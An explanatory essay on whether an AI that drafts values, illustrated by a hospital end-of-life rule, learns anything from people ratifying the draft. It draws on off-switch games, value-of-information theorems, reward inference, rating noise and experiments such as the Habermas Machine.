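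The theorem assumes that asking places no burden on the human. If interrupting Alice lowered her payoff by 1 unit, the second Rob would do better to book without asking. At the hospital, the burden falls on relatives of dying patients, who have to read about withdrawing ventilators, and a proposer that cares about them has to count it. So even in the model most favourable to asking, a confident proposer may have only a small reason to ask, and a modest burden on the people asked would outweigh it.

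### What free information is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that a person never expects to do worse by making a free observation before choosing than by choosing straight away. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in the 1920s.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof. A person has several possible acts and several hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on about the world. Act j is worth uᵢⱼ if hypothesis i is true. If she chooses now, she picks the act with the highest expected value, and gets

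maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

Suppose that she can first make an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. For each result she will revise her probabilities and pick whichever act then looks best. Before she knows the result, this plan is worth

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The value of choosing now is the same expression with "maxⱼ" moved to the front, because she must pick one act and keep it for every result. If she can instead choose separately for each result, she can still choose the same act every time, so she cannot do worse. She does better unless a single act is best whatever the result.

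That exception matters for ratification. Imagine that the hospital AI is 80% sure that families want an exception to the comfort rule for relatives who are on their way. The exception is worth 10 if they do and −10 if they don't, so adopting it now has an expected value of 6. A brief consultation might leave the AI either 90% or 60% sure. It would adopt the exception in both cases, so the expected value stays at 6 even though the consultation changes its beliefs. A better consultation might have an 80% chance of leaving it 95% sure and a 20% chance of leaving it only 20% sure. It would drop the exception in the second case, which raises the expected value to 7.2. Showing that a reaction changes the proposer's beliefs is therefore not enough to justify asking for it, because some possible reaction must also change the draft.

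Skyrms spells out the theorem's main assumptions. Observing must not disturb the thing observed. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and is sure that it is dry because he lit it earlier, but lighting it used it up. The person must also be certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who has no reason to want evidence, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him draw the opposite conclusion from any evidence.

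Neth argues that real AI systems may break the second assumption. Revising probabilities exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible machine would give some probability to its own updating going wrong. Such a machine will sometimes do better to refuse free information. The same is true of a machine that gives extra weight to worst cases, because it gives more weight to the possibility that the evidence will mislead it.

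The first assumption seems less likely to hold for ratification, though. Neth remarks in passing that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and a polished draft could likewise change what families want if they have not yet thought about dying. Their approval would then give the AI evidence partly about the draft's effect on them.

Good's theorem also applies equally to asking people and looking things up. According to Torsell, Good treated consulting existing records as one more observation, valuable on the same terms as any experiment. The theorem therefore implies that the hospital AI should both read the files and ask the families, if both are free. It does not establish how much asking would add once the AI has read everything.

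### When the human's observation is redundant

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) answers that question with a more general game. The robot has the same three options as before and both players still share a payoff, but now either player may have incomplete information. Chance picks a state of the world, and the human and the robot each receive one observation that depends on it. Neither sees the other's observation.

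An observation is redundant in their sense if it adds nothing about the state once the other party's observation is known. For the human's observation O_H, the AI's observation O_A and the state S, the condition is

P(S | O_A, O_H) = P(S | O_A).

They prove that if the human's observation is redundant given the AI's, some optimal pair of strategies has the AI never ask. If the AI's observation is redundant given the human's, some optimal pair has it always ask. In both cases, the better-informed party can decide at least as well as the other, so the pair loses nothing by leaving every decision to that party. This holds even if the better-informed party knows little. An AI that observes the state imprecisely can still leave people out if their observation is only a noisier version of its own.

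The original Off-Switch Game assumes that the human knows her own preferences and the robot knows nothing that she doesn't. Its theorem in favour of waiting follows partly from that assumption. Critics of ratification describe the opposite extreme, where people's observations add nothing to what the proposer already knows. They are right that a proposer with good aims doesn't need people's approval as evidence in that case.

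The converse also holds for at least some possible actions. If the human's observation is not redundant, then for at least one thing the AI might see, two different human observations imply different probabilities for the state. We can always imagine an action worth taking under one set of probabilities but not the other, and the AI should ask about that action. For the actions actually available to it, asking may still be worthless because of Good's exception.

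The definition also corrects the earlier claim that the evidence reply holds as long as the AI predicts people's reactions imperfectly. A reaction is redundant if the AI can predict it perfectly, but it can also be redundant if the AI can't. For example, the AI might be unable to predict whether a daughter will object because that depends on whether she slept. If her tiredness has no bearing on what she would want on reflection, the AI will learn nothing about her values from her answer, even though it couldn't predict it. Premise 3 of the evidence reply is true only if some of what the AI can't predict is about values.

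### The File Deletion Game

Most real cases fall between the extremes, and each party knows something the other doesn't. Garber and colleagues illustrate this with a woman who wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is either version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI's code works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero.

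| Her system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI never asks, it does best by running the legacy code, which averages +1, and breaking even on the modern code, for an overall payoff of ½. If it always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its request. Running the code averages −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves. Always asking therefore yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

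The best joint policy has an average payoff of 7/4. The AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can infer from a request that the code is modern, so she can approve it on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer. Across the four cases, the pair gains 3 and 5 when the code works, loses 1 when legacy code fails harmlessly on version 2.0, and gets 0 when she refuses, for a total of 7. If either of them knew both the code type and the version, the average would be 2.

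A proposer can use the same device. If the hospital AI sends families only the twenty rules it could not settle, instead of all four hundred, they can tell where it has doubts and which ones to examine closely. But the gain in the game depends on the woman understanding when the AI asks and when it doesn't. Garber and colleagues find that giving better information to a person who ignores what can be inferred from the request can lower the payoff. Families would therefore have to know that the other three hundred and eighty rules went through without their approval, and why.

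### Better-informed people and fewer questions

Garber and colleagues construct a case where an AI asks less as people learn more, the opposite of what one might expect. The woman's system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose she can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code is worse on average than not running it, so she refuses. If it is 2, she approves. The AI's best policy is to ask every time, which gives an expected payoff of 1. Now suppose she can see the whole number. She can then distinguish version 1.0, on which code B does serious damage, from version 1.1, on which it works well. The best policy is for the AI to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, which raises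 the expected payoff to 4/3. If the AI kept asking about both types, the expected payoff would be at most 7/6, because on version 1.1 she would not know which type she was approving.

Her extra knowledge is most useful when she knows that the code is type B, and the AI can tell her that only by staying silent when the code is type A. An AI that knows less may also consult people less. In another of the paper's examples, a bug-fixing assistant that can't tell whether code has some bugs or many consults the programmer less often than one that can. So giving an AI less information, or people more, won't reliably make the AI consult them.

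The difficulty in these games comes from limits on what the AI and the human can tell each other. If the AI could pass on everything it observed, it could always leave the decision to the human, and if the human could do the same, the AI would never need to ask. But letting the AI send more information doesn't always make it ask more often. In one constructed game, an AI that can send no information always asks, for a payoff of 7.5. An AI that can send either of two messages almost never asks, and gets 9.75. With three messages, it can describe its whole observation, and always asking is optimal again.

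If families spend months telling the hospital AI everything they know that bears on the draft, their ratification vote adds no evidence, because the consultation has already succeeded. The only remaining reasons to hold the vote are its role as a veto and the families' authority. Garber and colleagues caution that the shared payoff in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. If it does, a policy that raises the payoff by asking less is not clearly an improvement.

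### What the records could already contain

To apply the condition to values, let the state be what the people concerned would want on reflection. The AI's observation is everything in its records, and a daughter's observation is everything she knows about herself, her father and their situation. The critics' argument requires that her observation add no information about the state beyond what the AI's already provides.

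They have a good case, because a very capable AI would have far more than a list of ventilator requests. It could read memoirs by widows, court cases about withdrawing treatment, and interviews in which relatives say, many years later, what they regret. Much of this is closer to reflective judgment than a new reaction would be. The daughter knows how she feels tonight, but the AI may have thousands of accounts of how people who felt that way came to see it later. Those accounts might already contain everything her answer reveals about her reflective view, and the rest of her answer might come from fatigue or unlucky wording in the draft.

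The draft is also a general rule, and whether it is correct depends on what a great many people would want, so one more family's reaction hardly changes the estimate. Large parts of any statement of values are also not in doubt, such as that dying people would rather not be in pain.

The opposing case starts with two fathers whose records are identical. One told his daughter on the drive home from a funeral that he would want everyone in the room when he died. The other never said or thought anything of the kind. The conversation was never written down, so an AI that reads both files will draw the same conclusion about both men, however intelligent it is, and will be wrong about one of them. The daughter knows what her father told her, which the AI can't learn from his file.

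The point applies to more than single remarks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Algorithms that learn from behaviour alone therefore need a further rule for choosing among them. A more capable AI can choose more sensibly by using what it knows about similar people, but it will have the least evidence about people who leave few written traces and about practices so new that nobody has lived with the results.

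People can supply facts as well as values. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI with a person's exact utility function could still need to consult her, because she might know a key fact about the world that it lacked. For example, a nurse may know that the son's train has just arrived. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that an assistant should stay uncertain about a person's condition and her interpretation of the situation, as well as her preferences. If the draft says "no realistic chance of regaining awareness" and families take this to mean that the doctors are guessing, the AI can learn from their objections how its sentence reads. No older record could show this directly, although a good model of readers might predict it.

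The first father's remark is the clearest example of information that no AI could infer, but it supports asking at the bedside more than it supports ratification. It shows what is right for one man and barely affects the general rule. Without anyone approving a draft, the AI could learn from its records that such wishes are common and rarely written down, and draft a rule that tells staff to ask. Purely as a source of evidence, ratification is useful on questions where the records are thin for whole populations. How people would weigh a day of distress against a son's arrival may well be one, since families who faced that choice seldom recorded how close the decision was.

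Both cases assume that there is a state to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that if values are incommensurable, there is no true utility function for an assistance game to estimate. Being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. The objection is weaker against ratifying a single rule than against the general framework, because the AI only needs to know whether the rule is better than present practice, and people can often judge that without completely ranking their values. But a patient's comfort and his son's presence may be so different that neither outcome is better and they aren't equal either, in which case there would be nothing for a family's answer to be evidence of.

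Where there is something to discover, the hospitals could test whether families' first reactions are redundant by extending the trial in which families spend time on a ward and are then asked again. Before the families are asked again, the AI would forecast each family's later view twice, once from its records alone and once with the family's first reaction added. If adding first reactions did not make the forecasts more accurate across many families, then those reactions gave the AI no information beyond its records about what families would think after reflection.

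## What approvals, objections and confusion each reveal

The hospital AI has to work out what a daughter's first reaction probably means before it can use that reaction to update its forecast of her later view. If she objects to the comfort rule, she may value her father's life above his comfort, or she may have misread a clause because she was tired. The AI therefore needs a response model, an assumption about how likely each reaction is, given what people value.

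With a response model, the AI can apply Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about people's values by the probability of the reaction if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a reaction is equally likely under every hypothesis, the AI learns nothing about values from it.

### Reactions as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for response models. They treat a reaction as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick the option that leads to the better outcome. To use the recipe, a robot needs the set of options the person had and a "grounding function", written ψ, which maps each option to the robot behaviour that would result. People value outcomes, so without the grounding function the robot couldn't calculate what a sentence or a button press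 is worth to them.

If r(ψ(c)) is the value to the person of what follows from option c, the chance that she picks c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ she had. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best one.

A family voting on the comfort rule chooses between having the rule in force (approval) and keeping present practice (rejection). If the rule is better for them than present practice by d, the formula for the probability that they approve it reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). With β = 1, a family approves the rule 80% of the time if it is 1.4 units better for them, and 10% of the time if it is 2.2 units worse.

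On this account, even switching a robot off is data about what a person prefers. She could have let the robot carry on with its plan, but she chose to stop it where it was. The robot can infer that she probably prefers stopping there to the rest of the plan, and it can avoid similar plans later.

The options a person passes over are also evidence of what she values. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a grid towards a goal, and a simulated person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction leads through lava, so her best choice is to switch the robot off. A robot that considers the corrections she declined becomes more confident that lava is bad than a robot that ignores them. In another layout, her best choice is to correct the path, and the robot can infer from the unused off switch that she cares about reaching the goal.

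A family that could have struck out one clause but rejected the whole draft probably has a deeper complaint, though they may have had no time to edit. In a simulation where a person chose her type of feedback at random, a robot that treated that choice as informative ended up with badly mistaken beliefs.

It is also easy to get the grounding wrong. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot based on how well it does relative to their expectations. Relatives who feared that the AI would recommend ending treatment early might approve a mediocre rule out of relief. If they expect the AI to return with a better draft, they are comparing the rule with that draft when they say no, and they might still prefer the rule to present practice.

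### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a community's first priority in caring for dying people is either the patient's autonomy, the family's wishes, or the sanctity of life. The AI gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and writes a draft that puts autonomy first. Its response model for a single reader is as follows.

| If the community puts first | Approval | Objection | Confusion |
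|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Family | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Sanctity of life | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the reader approves, the AI multiplies 0.5 by 0.8, 0.3 by 0.3 and 0.2 by 0.1, which gives 0.40, 0.09 and 0.02. These add up to 0.51, so the new probability of autonomy is 0.40/0.51, or 78%. The same steps give the other results.

| Hypothesis | Before | After approval | After objection | After confusion |
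|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 50% | 78% | 15% | 33% |
| Family | 30% | 18% | 44% | 40% |
| Sanctity of life | 20% | 4% | 41% | 27% |

An approval mostly confirms what the AI already believed. An objection is strong evidence against the autonomy hypothesis but leaves the other two almost equally likely, so the AI can infer that its draft is probably wrong but not how to fix it. Confusion is weaker evidence than an objection, though in this example it still makes family the most likely hypothesis. Confusion also fits Jeon and colleagues' formula poorly, because people don't choose to be confused for the sake of the outcome. The AI would have to estimate how common confusion is from experience with other drafts.

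We can measure in bits how much the AI expects to learn from different ballots, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The AI starts with 1.49 bits of uncertainty about the three hypotheses. A yes-or-no ballot that counts confused readers as "no" removes about 0.28 bits on average. Recording confusion separately raises this only to 0.30.

Asking objectors for a reason helps much more. Suppose every objector cites either family or life. If the community puts autonomy first, 50% cite family, compared with 90% if it puts family first and 10% if it puts life first. The AI can then expect to learn about 0.45 bits. An objection that mentions family raises the probability that the community puts family first to 78%, and one that mentions life raises the probability that it puts life first to 76%. A line for comments on the ballot would therefore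 provide more than 1.5 times as much information as the vote alone.

Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot ask for whichever kind of feedback has the highest expected information, allowing for the person's time. In their simulations, demonstrations were best when the robot had little information, and comparisons became best later. The hospitals might do well to start by asking families to describe a good death they had witnessed, and later ask them to choose between two versions of a rule.

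People don't always volunteer reasons, though. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which a teacher could send a learner any message. The teachers praised or criticised in 63% of rounds, described what was good or bad about the options in 34%, and gave direct instructions in 6%. They tended to start with descriptions and switch to simple praise or criticism as the learner improved. Families may likewise give fewer reasons once the draft looks nearly right.

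There is some evidence that general descriptions are a robust kind of feedback. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description across ten simulated tasks, such as making a jointed figure walk. The descriptions, which scored or compared whole classes of similar situations, generally gave the best results and held up well when the researchers added errors. Combining all six types had mixed results, matching the best single type in one task but doing no better than the average type in another. A program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so we don't know whether people's descriptions would be as reliable.

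### Approval without agreement

People often answer questions they have no opinion on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train AI systems on people's ratings of their outputs. Respondents may answer just to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. When a survey adds a "don't know" option, the pattern of answers changes dramatically.

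In one dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange twice, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so we can't use the 25 to estimate how common ratings without a real preference are overall. But the typical rater in the dataset gave conflicting scores to more than half of the nearly identical exchanges they rated.

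In the worked example, suppose that half of all readers approve regardless of what they think, out of politeness or fatigue. The chances of approval under the three hypotheses rise to 0.90, 0.65 and 0.55, and a single approval now raises the probability of autonomy only to 60%. An objection remains equally strong evidence, because these automatic approvals halve the chance of an objection under every hypothesis. The AI should therefore give less weight to approvals, but not to objections, when readers may be approving out of politeness or fatigue.

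If the AI ignores politeness, asking more people makes it more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose the community puts family first and 100 people respond independently. About 65 will approve, 25 will object and 10 will be confused. An AI with the original response model would favour autonomy over family by more than ten million to one. With the corrected model, it would be confident of the right answer. The hospitals could estimate the share of automatic approvals by including a rule that contradicts itself and counting how many people approve it.

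Approval can also mislead when people don't know what else they could have asked for. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping and high prices. In some of their simulations, this sort of mistake led the robot to believe the opposite of the truth. A family might likewise approve the comfort rule without realising that it could have an exception for relatives who are still travelling. If the AI assumes that they considered and rejected the exception, it will conclude that they don't want one.

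### Objections to words and baffling drafts

Some objections are to the wording of a rule. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a person who rated one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 out of 100 for harmfulness and rated another request with the same meaning 0. Across all the pairs the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The hospitals could check for this by giving half the families a rule about "withdrawing treatment" and the other half the same rule with the phrase "allowing a natural death". If 40% of the first group objected but only 10% of the second did, most of the first group's objections were probably to the wording. But the gentler wording isn't necessarily the better test, because some families might approve it without realising that staff would switch off a ventilator.

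If a garbled clause confuses 60% of readers regardless of what they value, their confusion is not evidence about values, and the AI should rewrite the clause. If readers are still confused after several clear rewrites, it becomes more likely that the drafted values are muddled or far from the readers' own.

Readers can also misunderstand a draft without feeling confused. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the difference. In the hospital draft, a nurse might take "comfort" to mean freedom from pain, while a son might take it to mean his father is awake enough to talk. Both could approve the rule while disagreeing about what staff should do. The AI can uncover the disagreement by asking them how the rule would apply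 to a particular patient.

### Silence and disagreement

Many families will not reply, and what their silence means depends partly on what the hospitals told them. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers told some human trainers that the agent would take their silence as praase, and others that it would take it as criticism. The trainers changed how they used silence accordingly, and the agent had to adjust its interpretation to learn well. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, silence is a choice only for someone who knew that she could object. If the hospitals write "we will assume you agree unless we hear from you", silence is weak evidence of approval from a family that read the letter, and no evidence about the rule from a family that hasn't opened it.

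Families who do reply may disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends that researchers fix disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions, but keep and study disagreement that arises because the task draws on people's beliefs and experiences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that where raters preferred different AI responses, many of the prompts were underspecified, and each response suited a different valid reading. The causes can also combine. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that ambiguous language may lead different groups to interpret the same text in systematically different ways.

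Dropping the least consistent raters can change the result. In a second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. It is still unclear whether removing them produces better training data.

Disagreement can also expose a flaw in the hypotheses. The worked example assumes the whole community puts the same thing first. Suppose instead half put autonomy first and half put the sanctity of life first. Out of 100 readers, about 45 will approve the draft, 40 will object and 15 will be confused. These totals are closer to what the AI expects from a family-first community than from either of the others, so the AI will become almost certain that the community puts family first, although nobody in it does.

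The AI could detect the mistake if objectors gave their reasons. If the community really put family first, about 36 of the 40 objectors should cite family, but only about 6 will. But if the AI considers only its three original hypotheses, it will conclude that the community puts sanctity of life first, which is also wrong. It needs a fourth hypothesis, that the community is divided.

### People who answer in order to teach

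*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people change their behaviour when they know an AI will learn from it. The same may be true when people react to a draft, though we have so far assumed it is not. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. Those who knew they were training an AI were more insistent on fair shares. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU's article on the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

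An AI that treated their answers as ordinary play would overestimate how much money people usually give up for fairness. But the answers may be better evidence of how people want an AI to behave, which is more relevant to drafting values. A daughter might accept heavy sedation for her own father and still object to the rule, because she doesn't want the AI to make sedation routine.

An AI that considers that a person may be teaching it can sometimes learn from an answer that would otherwise be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. They have already stacked two blocks. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side, which is a correct move for either.

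A literal robot assumes she is only trying to build her shape and picks at random among equally good moves. If it initially assigned probability b to her wanting the first shape, that probability can now rise to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes her to be. If b was 0.2, the maximum is 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this by starting on top, since a block there belongs only to the shape she doesn't want.

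A "pragmatic" robot assumes that she expects it to learn from her move. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top, because that would have made her goal clear. She put it at the side, so the robot infers that she wants the first shape. If she is perfectly rational, this robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. The proof requires that each goal have its own signal and that signalling carry no penalty. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in simulation.

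*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) found that, in experiments with real people, literal robots did better than pragmatic ones even when people were trying to teach. This is probably because people who try to teach sometimes act literally anyway, and a literal robot's performance suffers less when it misjudges which they are doing. Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot responds more readily to what people do, which gives them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. For the hospital AI, the literal reading seems the safer default, because bereaved relatives are unlikely to choose their answers based on how an AI will interpret them. The AI could also ask them whether they were describing their own wishes or trying to influence the rule.

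### Would the proposer know what to show?

One objection to Bostrom's preview is that an AI missing part of our values probably can't tell which parts of the future we would dislike. The preview would then help only in the narrow range of cases where the AI lacks some details of our values but can still identify every place where those details matter. A response model doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only the hypotheses the AI already has.

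But a surprising answer can show the AI that it is missing something, even if it doesn't know what. Freedman and colleagues observe that when a person does something the robot's model ruled out, the robot can tell at once that the model is wrong and should fall back on some safe behaviour. Suppose that a daughter at the hospital writes "you stopped before my brother got there" and none of the AI's hypotheses made that complaint at all likely. The AI can then tell that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. A single yes or no can't show this, because the AI expects some of each.

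Some of the cases that people see can also be picked at random instead of by the AI. If a missing value causes trouble in one predicted death out of 50, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. If it causes trouble in one out of 10,000, the chance is only 1.5%. Random sampling can therefore reveal common mistakes, if somebody recognises them, but the objection still holds for rare and terrible ones.

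### Telling values from errors

The other objection is more fundamental. In the worked example, the AI already had a table of how people react, given their values. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the AI could not have learned that table from any amount of behaviour.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. Even an AI that knew π perfectly couldn't work out R, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the same behaviour. She may be pursuing R fairly well, she may want nothing and act from habit, or she may want the exact opposite of R and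 choose the worst option by her own standards wherever the first explanation has her choosing the best.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't help to prefer the simpler of two accounts that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. By this measure, the account with the reversed wants is about as simple as the sensible one, and some absurd accounts are among the simplest. They also argue, though they don't prove, that the sensible account is fairly complicated, because it has to specify exactly how strong each human bias is.

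If we swap the rows for autonomy and sanctity of life in the worked example's response model, an approval of the draft raises the probability of sanctity of life from 20% to 53%. If 80% of a community approves, then with the original table we would infer that it values autonomy, and with the swapped table that it values sanctity of life. Further votes can't show which table is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. An AI's designers could build some of them in, such as the assumption that people are more likely to answer according to their values when they have slept and understood the question. The designers can't simply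 rely on each person to say when she is being irrational, because such judgments can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

Built-in assumptions will never be exactly right, so it matters how much damage small errors do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny, deliberately constructed bias in behaviour can make the inferred reward function wildly wrong. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. A larger error is to treat people as merely noisy when they are systematically biased. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that this did far more harm than the biases themselves did when the robot modelled them correctly. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward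 because she can't see a larger one further off, and the robot will wrongly conclude that she doesn't much care for the larger one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is no reason to replace ratification with records, because an AI needs the same kind of assumptions to read values from either. Hospital files, memoirs and brain-based predictions of what someone would say all describe behaviour too. The hospitals could publish the response model alongside the draft. A relative who learns that the AI gives less weight to objections from exhausted families might well dispute that, and the AI could not settle the dispute by counting more votes.

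## Experiments in which AI drafts and people respond

The worked example used invented rates at which readers approve, object or get confused. Over the past few years, researchers have built systems in which a language model writes a statement of opinions or values and real people react to it. These systems give some evidence on whether the proposer can learn anything from reactions, although most handle opinions on public policy or small pieces of a value system, not a complete draft of values for an AI.

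### What people's reactions could change

The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each group considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members had five minutes to write their opinions privately, and wrote 65 words on average. One language model turned these opinions into candidate statements for the whole group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the candidates, and the machine used those predictions to choose which statements to show.

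The members then ranked the statements they saw, and each wrote a critique of the winner. The machine used the critiques to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, each member chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

The critiques changed the next draft, and the rankings decided which draft won. But one of the statements always won, so a group that disliked all of them could only give them low ratings. Reactions also affected later groups, because the team used people's rankings to train the model that predicts preferences, as the follow-up paper *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains.

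*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes an experiment that gave people more control. The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider in its reply. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, asked what they had paid attention to when making similar choices. It then drafted a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied, and 97% of them ended up with a card.

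GPT-4 also wrote stories about fictional people who stopped living by one card and started living by another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. The researchers added a link between the two cards to a "moral graph" only if a majority said yes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links. This majority rule was the closest any of these experiments came to a veto, although no single participant could block a link.

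OpenAI gave the public less power over its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four AI-written responses and explained their choices. They did not review the Spec itself. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and OpenAI looked for places where the model's rankings differed from the participants' rankings.

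A researcher and a reasoning model separately proposed changes to close these gaps. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and adopted some, deferred some and set some aside. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so their reactions could influence the next version but not stop it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

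*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023, later revised) describes surveys on abortion policy from August 2024. A first group of 100 US residents wrote down their views, and a program built on the language model GPT-4o condensed these into five statements. A second group of 100 then rated the statements. The researchers used the ratings only to measure the statements' quality, and nobody revised the statements afterwards.

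A newer system lets the AI react on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews a user, then joins debates that the user may not know about. The agent writes an opinion for the user, ranks possible group statements, and can propose statements of its own. The user can edit or withdraw the opinion at any time, and the site then recalculates which group statement wins. A weekly email shows each user one recent action that may have misrepresented them, but users count as participants even if they never open it.

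| System | How people react | Does it change a later draft? | Does it decide whether a draft stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Critiques and rankings | Yes | Only by choosing between drafts |
| Moral graph | Edits to their own card, votes on links | Yes, their own card | Yes, for their own card and, by majority, for links |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | Rankings of sample responses, with reasons | Yes, if internal review agrees | No |
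| Generative social choice | Ratings by a second group | No | No |
| Habermolt | Edits and withdrawals | Yes | Yes, for their own opinion only |

None of these systems let people reject a whole statement of values and keep the old arrangements, as the hospitals' families could. But Fish and colleagues suggest something similar for high-stakes uses. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the AI's, and the AI's set would take effect only if no large group preferred a participant's statement to those in the set.

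Nobody seems to have published a trial yet in which the public is asked to approve a complete AI-drafted constitution. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that a country such as Denmark write a constitution for its national AI model and keep revising it with its citizens. If disagreement persisted after discussion and followed social lines, the document would print the minority's wording beside the majority's. So far they have tested the process only on simulated citizens. The constitution remained stable when half of these citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberating committee acted in good faith.

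### Did critiques improve the draft?

The Habermas Machine experiments are the most direct test of whether people's reactions improve an AI's draft. In three rounds with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first draft 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

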